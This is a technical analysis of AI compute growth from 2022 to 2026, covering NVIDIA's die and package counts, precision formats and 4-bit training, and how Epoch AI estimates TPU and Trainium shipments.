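| H20 | 1 | 0.96 million | 0.14 million | 0.53 million | 0.08 million |
| B200 | 2 | 0.20 million | 0.51 million | 1.40 million | 3.54 million |
| B300 | 2 | – | – | 0.94 million | 2.37 million |
| Total | | 3.84 million | 3.32 million | 3.58 million | 6.69 million |

In ten months of 2025, NVIDIA sold fewer packages than in all of 2024 but about twice as much computing capacity. If each Blackwell package is counted as two H100-sized dies, sales rose from 4.0 million dies to 5.9 million. Speed per unit of silicon area rose by a factor of 1.37, from 0.82 to 1.13 times the H100's.

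The H20 makes that result look like better support for Dean's forecast of a 1.36-fold rise in density from 2024 to 2025 than it is. The H20 has the silicon of an H100 but only 15% of its rated speed. NVIDIA sold fewer H20s in 2025, partly because the US government stopped exports in April, and this raised the average speed of its silicon. With the H20 excluded from both years, speed per unit of area rose only 1.19-fold.

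#### Three years, three sources of growth

The next table compares NVIDIA's third quarters in successive years because the data for the end of 2025 are incomplete. The export versions of the A100 and H100 are assumed to have the same dies as the originals.

| Third quarter | Packages | Area per package | Speed per unit of area | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | ×1.81 | ×0.99 | ×2.59 | ×4.6 |
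| 2023 to 2024 | ×2.67 | ×1.00 | ×0.91 | ×2.4 |
| 2024 to 2025 | ×0.97 | ×1.86 | ×1.58 | ×2.9 |
| Whole period | ×4.66 | ×1.83 | ×3.75 | ×32 |

A different factor dominated each year. In the first year, NVIDIA switched from the A100 to the H100. The two dies are almost the same size, but the H100 is more than three times as fast at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision. It has a new design and uses a newer TSMC process, and how much each contributed to the speedup can't be determined from the rated speeds.

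In the second year, all the growth came from selling more packages. Average speed per unit of area fell because the H20 made up a quarter of the packages by the third quarter of 2024 but only 5% of the capacity.

In the third year, the number of packages fell by 3%, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, while capacity nearly tripled. Without the H20, capacity grew by a factor of 1.28 × 1.88 × 1.25 = 3.0, and the second die in each Blackwell package accounted for 57% of that growth. None of the growth came from a new generation of TSMC's process. Anyone counting packages would have thought NVIDIA needed about as much silicon as the year before, but it needed 1.8 times as much.

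Epoch AI's model probably understates the change, because its Blackwell count is lower than Huang's. The missing packages would add about 0.9 million dies.

Over the whole period, 44% of the growth came from more packages, 18% from more area per package and 38% from more speed per unit of area. The period included only two changes of generation, so these averages are a poor guide to any single year.

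#### Other designers

The sales table doesn't give die areas, so for the other designers we can only separate the number of packages from the speed of each.

| Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Packages | Speed per package | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | ×0.97 | ×2.94 | ×2.85 |
| Google | ×1.40 | ×3.12 | ×4.36 |
| AMD | ×0.80 | ×1.50 | ×1.20 |
| Huawei | ×1.78 | ×1.65 | ×2.93 |
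| All four | ×1.13 | ×2.52 | ×2.85 |

The table leaves out Amazon because a later company disclosure showed that Epoch AI's January figures for it were too high. Including those figures would change the totals only slightly, to 1.2 times the packages and 2.9 times the H100e.

AMD shipped a fifth fewer packages than the year before but added more computing capacity. Huawei was the only one of the four for which the number of packages mattered more than their speed. Its figures are the roughest, because Epoch AI mostly divided analysts' yearly estimates evenly between quarters.

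Speed per package is bound to account for more of the growth in a year when a new chip generation takes over. Epoch AI's later figures by chip type are sparser, but it estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in H100e in the third quarter of 2026, and about 70% of that growth came from an increase in the number of packages.

### How fast compute sales have grown

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI compute, and they differ mainly in what they cover.

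| Published | Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older series | Total computing power of NVIDIA chips | since 2019 | 2.3x |
| January 2026 | H100e sold per quarter, all designers covered | since 2022 | 3.3x |
| May 2026 | Stock of H100e | during 2025 | about 3x |
| May 2026 | New H100e | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7x |
| October 2026 | H100e sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5x |

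The Epoch AI series in the first row dates from when Hopper chips made up 77% of NVIDIA's total, so it largely predates the switch to Blackwell.

The 3.3x rate has a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x and corresponds to a doubling time of seven months. The accompanying text describes it as the growth rate of total available capacity, but Epoch AI calculated it by fitting a line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. Total capacity grows at the same rate as sales only if sales growth stays steady for long enough.

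Most of the drop from 3.3x in January 2026 to 2.5x in October comes from a different starting date rather than a slowdown. The 3.3x rate includes the sixfold growth of 2023. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the January table shows growth of about 2.6x a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and might just reflect the gap between Blackwell and Rubin.

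The choice of growth rate makes a large difference to a forecast. If designers sold about 10 million H100e in 2025, sales would reach 109 million in 2027 at 3.3x growth a year, but about 62 million at 2.5x. The second figure is close to AI 2027's 60 million. An auditor who used the older 3.3x rate would conclude that AI 2027 had assumed a marked slowdown, when it had assumed roughly the recent trend.

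#### Spending as a cross-check

Growth in compute also equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing capacity per dollar. This calculation doesn't require counting packages or dies, so it provides a partly independent check.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025 and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, those rates imply that the compute added in 2025 would be 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times that added in 2024, but it was 2.7 times.

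Blackwell's price explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's sales table uses about $25,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a B200, which puts the B200 at about $14,600 per H100e. Switching to the B200 therefore bought 1.7 times as much rated speed per dollar, well above a normal year's improvement. The B300, at $43,000 and the same 8-bit speed, costs about $17,000 per H100e. The higher price mostly pays for memory, so moving from the B200 to the B300 lowers H100e per dollar.

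The check is loose because capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and servers, and the share that goes to chips can change from year to year.

### Growth in the largest AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues split growth similarly, but for individual AI supercomputers rather than world sales. They collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, then fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they came online. All speeds are dense 16-bit rates, so precision stays fixed.

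The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x). The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year, so each accounts for half of the growth. Hardware costs rose 1.9x a year, which implies speed per dollar improved about 1.3x a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chips in general.

The leading systems at either end of the period show the same even split. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 of NVIDIA's V100 chips in 2019, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each about 7.9 times as fast, for a total speed about 57 times Summit's. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That must be a misprint for 3.5 × 10¹⁸, since the text says that Colossus is more than 50 times as fast.)

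These rates can't be applied directly to world production. The number of chips in a leading system can rise even if factories make no more chips than before, because one owner can put more of them on a single site. Speed per chip also rose faster in these systems than the 1.38x a year for AI chips generally, probably because their owners buy the best chips available. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and underrepresents Google's TPUs.

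The 1.6x annual growth in speed per chip came almost entirely from better silicon. The V100, A100 and H100 each have one die of about the same size, and hardly any Blackwell systems were running when the data ended. Since then, NVIDIA's speed per package has grown largely through extra silicon, so a projection that continues the 1.6x rate doesn't show how much silicon each future chip will contain.

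Pilz and colleagues make such a projection for June 2030, with a leading system of 2 million chips that runs at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Each chip would need to be about ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. If speed per unit of area improves 1.35x a year from the H100's level in March 2025, it will be 4.8 times as high by June 2030, and each package will need the area of about 2.1 H100 dies to make up the rest. The 2 million chips would then contain as much silicon as 4.2 million H100s. If speed per unit of area improves only 1.2x a year, roughly the rate Rubin's 16-bit rating suggests, the chips would need as much silicon as 7.8 million H100s.

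## Lower precision

The growth splits above hold precision fixed, but chip designers have also raised rated speeds by calculating with fewer bits. At the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA (2023) broke down a thousandfold increase over ten years in the speed at which a single chip runs AI models. It attributed about 16x to changes in number format, from 32 bits down to 8, 12.5x to more complex instructions, 2x to sparsity, and 2.5x to better manufacturing processes. On a logarithmic scale, number formats account for 40% of the growth. Without them, speed would have risen about 1.5x a year instead of 2x.

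### Why fewer bits need less silicon

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary. To multiply two 4-bit whole numbers, it multiplies each bit of the first by each bit of the second, using 16 simple circuits called AND gates. Adders then sum the 16 results in their proper columns. An n-bit multiplier needs roughly n² AND gates and adders, according to *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021), so an 8-bit multiplier needs about 64 of each and a 16-bit one about 256. Area and energy also grow roughly with n², so halving the bits cuts each to about a quarter.

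Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give the scale, and the mantissa bits give the digits. A circuit multiplies two such numbers by multiplying their digits and adding their exponents. Only the multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the number of mantissa bits matters more than the total.

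| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last column includes a leading digit that the formats don't store, so BF16 has 8 × 8 products rather than 7 × 7. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a much wider range of sizes with fewer digits.

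The rest of the circuit shrinks more slowly. In the designs that *Jack Unit* (2025) describes, the core that multiplies the digits takes up 73% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but only 54% of an FP8 one. Each product then goes into an accumulator, which keeps a running total. An accumulator's size grows in proportion to the number of bits, not the square of that number. *Learning from Students* (2024) reports that with FP4 inputs, the accumulator is 14% larger than the multiplier. The total also needs more digits than the inputs, and Blackwell chips output it in 32 bits even when the inputs have 4.

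Formats with the same number of bits can require different numbers of gates. A circuit for FP8 with four exponent bits needs 53% more gates than one for 8-bit integers (INT8), and 183% more if the FP8 circuit accumulates in 32 bits, according to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023).

### Why the speed usually doubles

Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's rated speed. The A100, for example, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and twice as fast again at 4. If only the multipliers mattered, speed would quadruple, because four times as many would fit into the same area. One reason it doesn't is that the accumulators don't shrink much. Another is probably the supply of data, since wiring that delivers a fixed number of bits per clock cycle can deliver only twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The arithmetic units are also a small part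 of the chip. *Learning from Students* assumes they take up about 10% of its area and memory about 60%.

Designers can depart from this pattern by giving one format more silicon than another. The B300's 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, NVIDIA gave up some INT8 and 64-bit speed to make 4-bit arithmetic faster. NVIDIA rates an eight-chip B200 server at 72,000 trillion INT8 operations per second and the equivalent B300 server at 3,000 trillion. An H100 server has 32,000 trillion, so a B300 would count as less than a tenth of an H100 if chips were compared by INT8 rate.

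Using fewer bits does not always make a chip faster. Blackwell chips process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Trainium3's 4-bit and 8-bit rates are equal, as are the TPU v4's 8-bit and 16-bit rates.

### How 4-bit formats work

An FP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The values inside an AI model vary far too much in size to fit this list directly. The usual solution is to divide the values into small blocks and store one scale factor with each. The chip multiplies the numbers within a block, then applies the scale factors to the partial result.

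Blackwell supports two such formats. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values, and its scale factors must be powers of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses blocks of 16, and its scale factors are FP8 numbers, which can also take values between powers of two. Because FP8 scale factors cover a narrower range than MXFP4's, NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale factor for the whole tensor (the array that contains the blocks).

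Suppose the largest value in a block is 4.5. Dividing it by 6, the largest FP4 value, gives an ideal scale factor of 0.75. MXFP4 can't store 0.75, so the factor is rounded up to 1, and 4.5 becomes 4. NVFP4 can store 0.75 (leaving aside the factor for the whole tensor), so 4.5 is stored exactly as 6 × 0.75. A smaller value of 1.1 becomes 1 in MXFP4 and 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 in NVFP4.

The scale factors take up memory. An 8-bit factor shared by 16 values adds half a bit to each, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per value, and MXFP4 uses 4.25. This is why NVIDIA claims a memory saving of about 1.8x over FP8 rather than 2x. The extra circuitry is minor, as *M2XFP* (2026) found an NVFP4 arithmetic unit to be only 2.3% larger than an MXFP4 one.

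### From the H100 to the B300

How much the B300 improves on the H100 depends on which dense rates one compares. The rates below are in trillions of operations per second, and the B300 figures are for the chip in a GB300 system.

| Precision | H100 | B300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5x |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5x |
| Lowest each chip supports | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 7.6x |

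NVIDIA's advertised 7.5x gain from the H100 to the B300 compares 8-bit operations on the H100 with 4-bit operations on the B300. At 8 bits, the B300 is 2.5x as fast as the H100. The remaining factor of 3 is the gap between the B300's own 8-bit and 4-bit rates.

Part of the 3x comes from hardware. Halving the bits would normally give 2x, and NVIDIA added another 1.5x by favouring 4-bit arithmetic. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits, as TPP does, gives a gain of 3.8x.

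The 7.6x figure applies only to models that work in 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it would have to run such a model at its 8-bit speed, and the B300's rated 4-bit speed is 7.6 times that. Anyone who keeps using 8 bits gets 2.5x, mostly from the B300's second die, which by itself doubles the speed. AI 2027's 100 million H100e would take 40 million B300s at 8 bits, or 13 million if each B300 counted at its 4-bit rate.

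NVIDIA's promotional comparisons have the same problem. NVIDIA projects that a B300 will train models up to 2.6 times as fast as an H100 when both use FP8, which is close to the ratio of their ratings. For running models, it projects a 30-fold gain in output, but in that comparison the B300 uses FP4 while the H100 uses FP8, and the two run different serving software.

The B300 has a dense 4-bit rate of 13,500 when sold outside a GB300 system, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. The table in Tom's Hardware lists 8-bit rates of 4,500 for the B200 and 10,000 for the B300, but the first figure is dense and the second appears to be sparse, so the table probably overstates the increase.

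### Training in 8 and 4 bits

These ratings are useful only if models still learn properly with so few bits. Developers have largely settled that question for 8 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an 8-bit training method with its V3 model in December 2024. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (September 2025), NVIDIA described 8-bit training as widely adopted and used a version of DeepSeek's method as the baseline for its 4-bit experiments.

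NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), once mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and once mostly in FP8, an 8-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and just over 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit model). On coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise.

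Rounding everything to 4 bits didn't work alone, so NVIDIA added several techniques. One spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding. Another scales weights in square blocks of 16 × 16, so that the rounded weights are the same in both directions of the calculation. A third randomly rounds gradients, the values used to update the weights, up or down. A value of 2.2, for instance, becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, so the errors average out. Loss got worse when NVIDIA removed any of these techniques.

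#### What stays at higher precision

Training a layer of a model takes three large matrix multiplications: one to compute its output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how its weights should change. NVIDIA runs these in 4 bits in most layers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it left 16% of these layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network, because training diverged (the loss rose sharply) when every layer used FP4. It also kept BF16 or FP32 for the attention calculations, which relate each token to the others, and for the steps that turn tokens into numbers and back.

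The optimiser, which updates the weights, keeps its own 32-bit copy of them, along with the gradients and its running averages, also in 32 bits. With the common Adam optimiser, this takes four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, per parameter. The NVFP4 copy of a parameter takes about 0.6 bytes, so training in 4 bits saves much less memory than you might expect from the name.

The 16-bit layers also hold back the speed. On a GB300, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists FP4 as six times as fast as BF16. If 16% of the layers' work stays in BF16, the best possible speedup for those multiplications is

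1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 6) ≈ 3.3x.

The whole run speeds up by less than the matrix multiplications do, because attention, communication between chips and converting numbers to 4 bits also take time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speedup of only about 20% over BF16 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Larger models may do better, since they usually spend more of their time on matrix multiplication.

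#### Results from 2026

The largest 4-bit training run so far seems to be the one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), whose model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) report smaller experiments. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison of methods and combines the best features of earlier ones.

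| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit run | just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | about 1.5% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 16-bit run | 0.59% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | short 16-bit branches | under 0.4% |
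| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit run | 0.87% to 2.88% |

The last row covers six methods, one of which uses MXFP4. It is noisy because it is based on the loss for a single batch of data.

The Nemotron figure looks the best but is the hardest to interpret. NVIDIA didn't train a second copy of the model in 16 bits from the start. It took the 4-bit model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. For the first two copies, the gap rose slightly during that time, to about 0.33%, so a full 16-bit run might have finished further ahead. The third gap fell to 0.03%, but training later became unstable in both versions, so that result is weak evidence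 that the gap had closed. (Switching to 16 bits didn't cure the instability.)

Closing a loss gap of 1% can take more than a third more training tokens. When NVIDIA trained its 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, the final loss was about 2.5% above the 16-bit model's, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If NVFP4's remaining 1.5% gap closed at the same rate, which NVIDIA did not test, closing it would take around 60% more tokens. Training in 4-bit would still bring a net gain if it were three times as fast, but not if it were only 20% faster.

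Finishing the run in 16 bits closes most of the gap with less compute. NVIDIA recommends this where loss matters most. The schedule for *Dory1.0-4B* uses NVFP4 for about the first 4.5 trillion tokens, then BF16 up to 6 trillion.

Researchers haven't settled whether some layers always need higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with all its layers in NVFP4, and it diverged after 300 billion tokens even with their best method. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* completed training on 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting its first or last layers. Its smaller size or unusual design could explain the difference. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods doesn't stabilize until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to which method is best.

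### Running models in 4 bits

Running a trained model needs only the first of the three multiplications and involves no gradients to round, so 4 bits should be easier to use than in training. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 and NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the model's speed with that of three other publicly released models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.5, with all four running in NVFP4 on GB200 chips. Serving large models in 4 bits is therefore practical, although a speed test doesn't measure how much accuracy each model lost. NVIDIA claims that NVFP4 is often within about 1% of FP8's accuracy.

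The loss of accuracy may depend on how a developer trained the model. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a finished model does more damage if the model was trained on more data. Beyond some point, extra training data would make the rounded model worse.

### How much further precision can fall

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and if each doubled speed as usual, together they would quadruple it. A forecaster who projects another thousandfold speedup in a decade would be wrongly assuming that the number of bits can keep falling at the old rate.

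Kumar and colleagues offer a way to judge whether the remaining steps are worthwhile. They treat a model trained with fewer bits as if it had fewer parameters. *QuEST* (2025) writes a version of this idea as

loss = A × (N × eff(P))^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that still count at precision P. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

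Lower precision is worthwhile if the extra speed lets a developer add more parameters than rounding effectively removes. When halving the bits doubles the speed, a developer can train twice as many parameters in the same time, so eff(P) can fall by up to half before the switch stops being worthwhile. On a B300, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit, so eff(P) can fall to a third of its 8-bit value.

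*QuEST*, which responds to Kumar and colleagues, found that training remained stable down to 1-bit weights and activations (the values that pass between layers). But the best trade-off was at around 4 bits, slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than anything higher. In the formula in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), each added bit likewise helps less than the last, so the bits that remain at 4 contribute more than those developers have already removed.

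The formulas are uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) tested an earlier precision law on floating-point training and found large deviations. Its own results imply that, at low precision, more training data helps only up to a limit. Larger models and smaller scaling blocks raise that limit, which may be why Nemotron 3 Ultra could use 20 trillion tokens. There is little theory to rely on so far, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes current understanding as mostly empirical.

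Hardware also gains less from going below 4 bits, because an FP4 multiplication involves only four one-bit products and the accumulator is already larger than the multiplier. Scale factors that take half a bit per value add 12.5% to the size of a 4-bit number but 50% to that of a 1-bit number. NVIDIA lists no Blackwell format below 4 bits.

The claim that lower precision is nearly used up as a source of growth is mostly right for rated speed. Designers can still give 4-bit arithmetic more of the chip, as NVIDIA did with the B300, but that can't continue for long. Actual use has more room to improve, because developers who now train in 8 or 16 bits could move to 4 bits on chips they already own and do more work without any increase in H100e.

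### Precision and training totals

Estimates of training compute in FLOP usually ignore precision. A common rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × tokens, with no term for the number of bits. Using the 55 billion parameters that Nemotron 3 Ultra applies to each token, its training comes to

6 × 55 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The FLOP total would be the same in BF16. But at peak rates, 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 77,000 chip-days on H100s at 16 bits and about 5,100 on B300s at 4 bits. Real runs take longer, and only part of the work uses 4 bits, but the hardware needed for a given FLOP total can still differ by a large factor.

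Precision also affects any utilisation calculated from such a total. Dean's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a large 2024 run implied a utilisation of 29% against the H100's 16-bit peak. If the run had used 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips over the same four months would have run at about 14% of their 8-bit peak.

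## TPUs, Trainium and other custom accelerators

NVIDIA supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest comes from custom accelerators, which a company designs mainly for its own data centres. The two largest families are Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainiums. Their rated speeds convert to H100e the same way a GPU's does. The number of chips in each generation is harder to find out, because Google and Amazon disclose much less than NVIDIA does.

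### How custom accelerators differ from GPUs

Programmers can adapt a GPU to many tasks. A TPU has fixed circuits for multiplying large matrices, which make it efficient at AI work but less flexible, as Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní* explains. NVIDIA's GPUs also contain matrix units, and an H100e figure counts only the peak rate of those units, so it doesn't measure the GPU's extra flexibility.

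A chip with a higher rated speed doesn't always have more memory. In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. The 8t has the higher rated speed but only 216 GB of HBM, compared with 288 GB for the 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

Google also links its chips in much larger groups, called pods. A TPU v7 pod can hold 9,216 chips, or about 21,500 H100e, while NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 chips, or 180 H100e, so counts of "systems" can't be compared between the two companies. Pod size can also be ambiguous, because some chips may be inactive. Tom's Hardware describes a TPU 8i pod as 36 groups of 32 chips, or 1,152 in total, of which up to 1,024 are active.

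The last difference is who orders the wafers. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the manufacturing from TSMC and sells Google the finished chips. A list of TSMC's customers may therefore show TPU wafers under Broadcom, and an auditor who adds a separate estimate for Google would count them twice. Epoch AI assigns these wafers to Google. Amazon designs Trainium at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip.

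This arrangement also hides chips still in production. NVIDIA reports the value of its unfinished and unsold chips, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate recent manufacturing. Google's and Amazon's accounts don't include such chips until their suppliers ship them, so Epoch AI has to extrapolate from other evidence.

### TPU generations

Google has usually produced a small, cheap TPU (the v5e and v6e) alongside a larger one with more memory (the v5p and v7). Epoch AI assumes that Google kept buying the v5p through 2025, even after the newer v6e reached full production, because the v5p's larger memory suits some training work better.

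"Small" refers to cost and memory more than speed. The v6e is worth 0.93 H100e, nearly five times as much as the v5e, and the v7 is worth 2.3. Older chips widen the range. Epoch AI counts 20,656 of Google's 2020 TPU v4i chips as 1,440 H100e, or 0.07 each. One v7 has the rated speed of about 33 v4i chips.

The computing capacity implied by a TPU count therefore depends on the chips' generation. Anthropic, for example, has committed to more than a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). A million v7 chips have about 2.5 times the rated capacity of a million v6e chips. Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of its TPUs and renting about 600,000 from Google, so adding Anthropic's total to Google's would count the rented ones twice.

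#### The 2026 chips

Google claims that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of its predecessor (Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*). The 8t pod is rated at 121 × 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per second and a full v7 pod at about 42.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, so the ratio of 2.8 compares different precisions. If the 8t follows the usual pattern and runs half as fast at 8 bits, each chip is about 1.4 times as fast as a v7 at that precision and worth 3.2 H100e.

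The 8i is harder to convert because its published ratings give the same rate per chip but label it with different precisions. Tom's Hardware lists 10.1 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. Lupa.cz lists 11.6 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second for a pod of 1,152 chips, which is also 10.1 × 10¹⁵ per chip. If the 8-bit label is right, the chip is worth 5.1 H100e. If the rate is for 4 bits and halves at 8, the chip is worth 2.6, barely more than a v7. Both labels could also be right, since Trainium3 has equal 4-bit and 8-bit rates.

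### Trainium generations

At about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e, a site with a million of them holds

1,000,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 670,000 H100e.

Amazon planned to have a million Trainium2 chips at its New Carlisle campus by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 714,000 were running there in late December, equivalent to 476,000 H100e. Reading the plan as a million H100e already in place would give more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

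Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is rated at 1.3 H100e, about twice as much as Trainium2. It is unclear how many Amazon has. Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would produce 180,000 that year. If Amazon received them all, they would have increased its number of second- and third-generation Trainium chips by 13% but their total computing capacity by about a quarter.

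Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its sales estimates for 2025. It projected that Amazon would receive 390,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026 and, for simplicity, treated them all as Trainium2. That gives about 260,000 H100e, but the total would be about 500,000 H100e if they were all Trainium3.

Older chips cause the opposite problem. Trainium1 and Inferentia2, an Amazon chip for running models, each have about 30% of Trainium2's rated speed. Epoch AI thinks Amazon deployed between 200,000 and a million older chips in 2024, along with about 300,000 Trainium2s. At the high end, the older chips would have outnumbered the Trainium2s by more than three to one but provided about the same total computing power.

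Counts from other companies can be even less informative. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Cambricon sold about 39,000 chips in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that more than a third were small embedded chips that brought in about 0.5% of its revenue.

### Broadcom's shipments in 2026

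Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the computing capacity, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The gain per chip is

2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21.

In the second quarter, about 485,000 chips provided 1 million H100e, or 2.06 H100e per chip. In the third quarter, roughly 800,000 chips provided 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip.

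Epoch AI attributes the rise to a shift towards more powerful chips. The second-quarter average would fit a mix of about 80% v7s and 20% v6es. But replacing every v6e with a v7 would raise the average only to 2.3 H100e per chip, so either the new mix includes a faster chip or the rounded figures overstate the gain. For instance, 1.95 million H100e across 850,000 chips would also average 2.3.

Broadcom began production shipments of a faster chip, the 8i, in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in early August (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Suppose the rest of the shipments were v7s. If the 8i is worth 5.1 H100e, it would have to make up only 6% of shipments to bring the average to 2.5 H100e. If it is worth 2.6, it would have to make up about three-quarters, which seems unlikely so soon after production began.

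### How Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs

Google doesn't publish the number of TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's revenue:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ average price.

Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its managers said that about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking. By an outside estimate, Google accounted for about 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Google's capital spending, which grew about 75% in 2025, provides a rough check. Applying the same growth to the $7–7.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates Google spent with Broadcom in 2024 would give $12–13 billion.

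The average price is harder to find. Epoch AI first estimates what each TPU costs to make by adding up the logic die, the HBM, the packaging, and other parts such as the circuit board. It then adds Broadcom's profit using

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, so the same chip could sell for between $2,000 and about $2,900. Its estimates for each generation are below.

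| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Other analysts mostly agree with these prices, but one research firm puts the v7 at $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would correspond to 50% more v7s.

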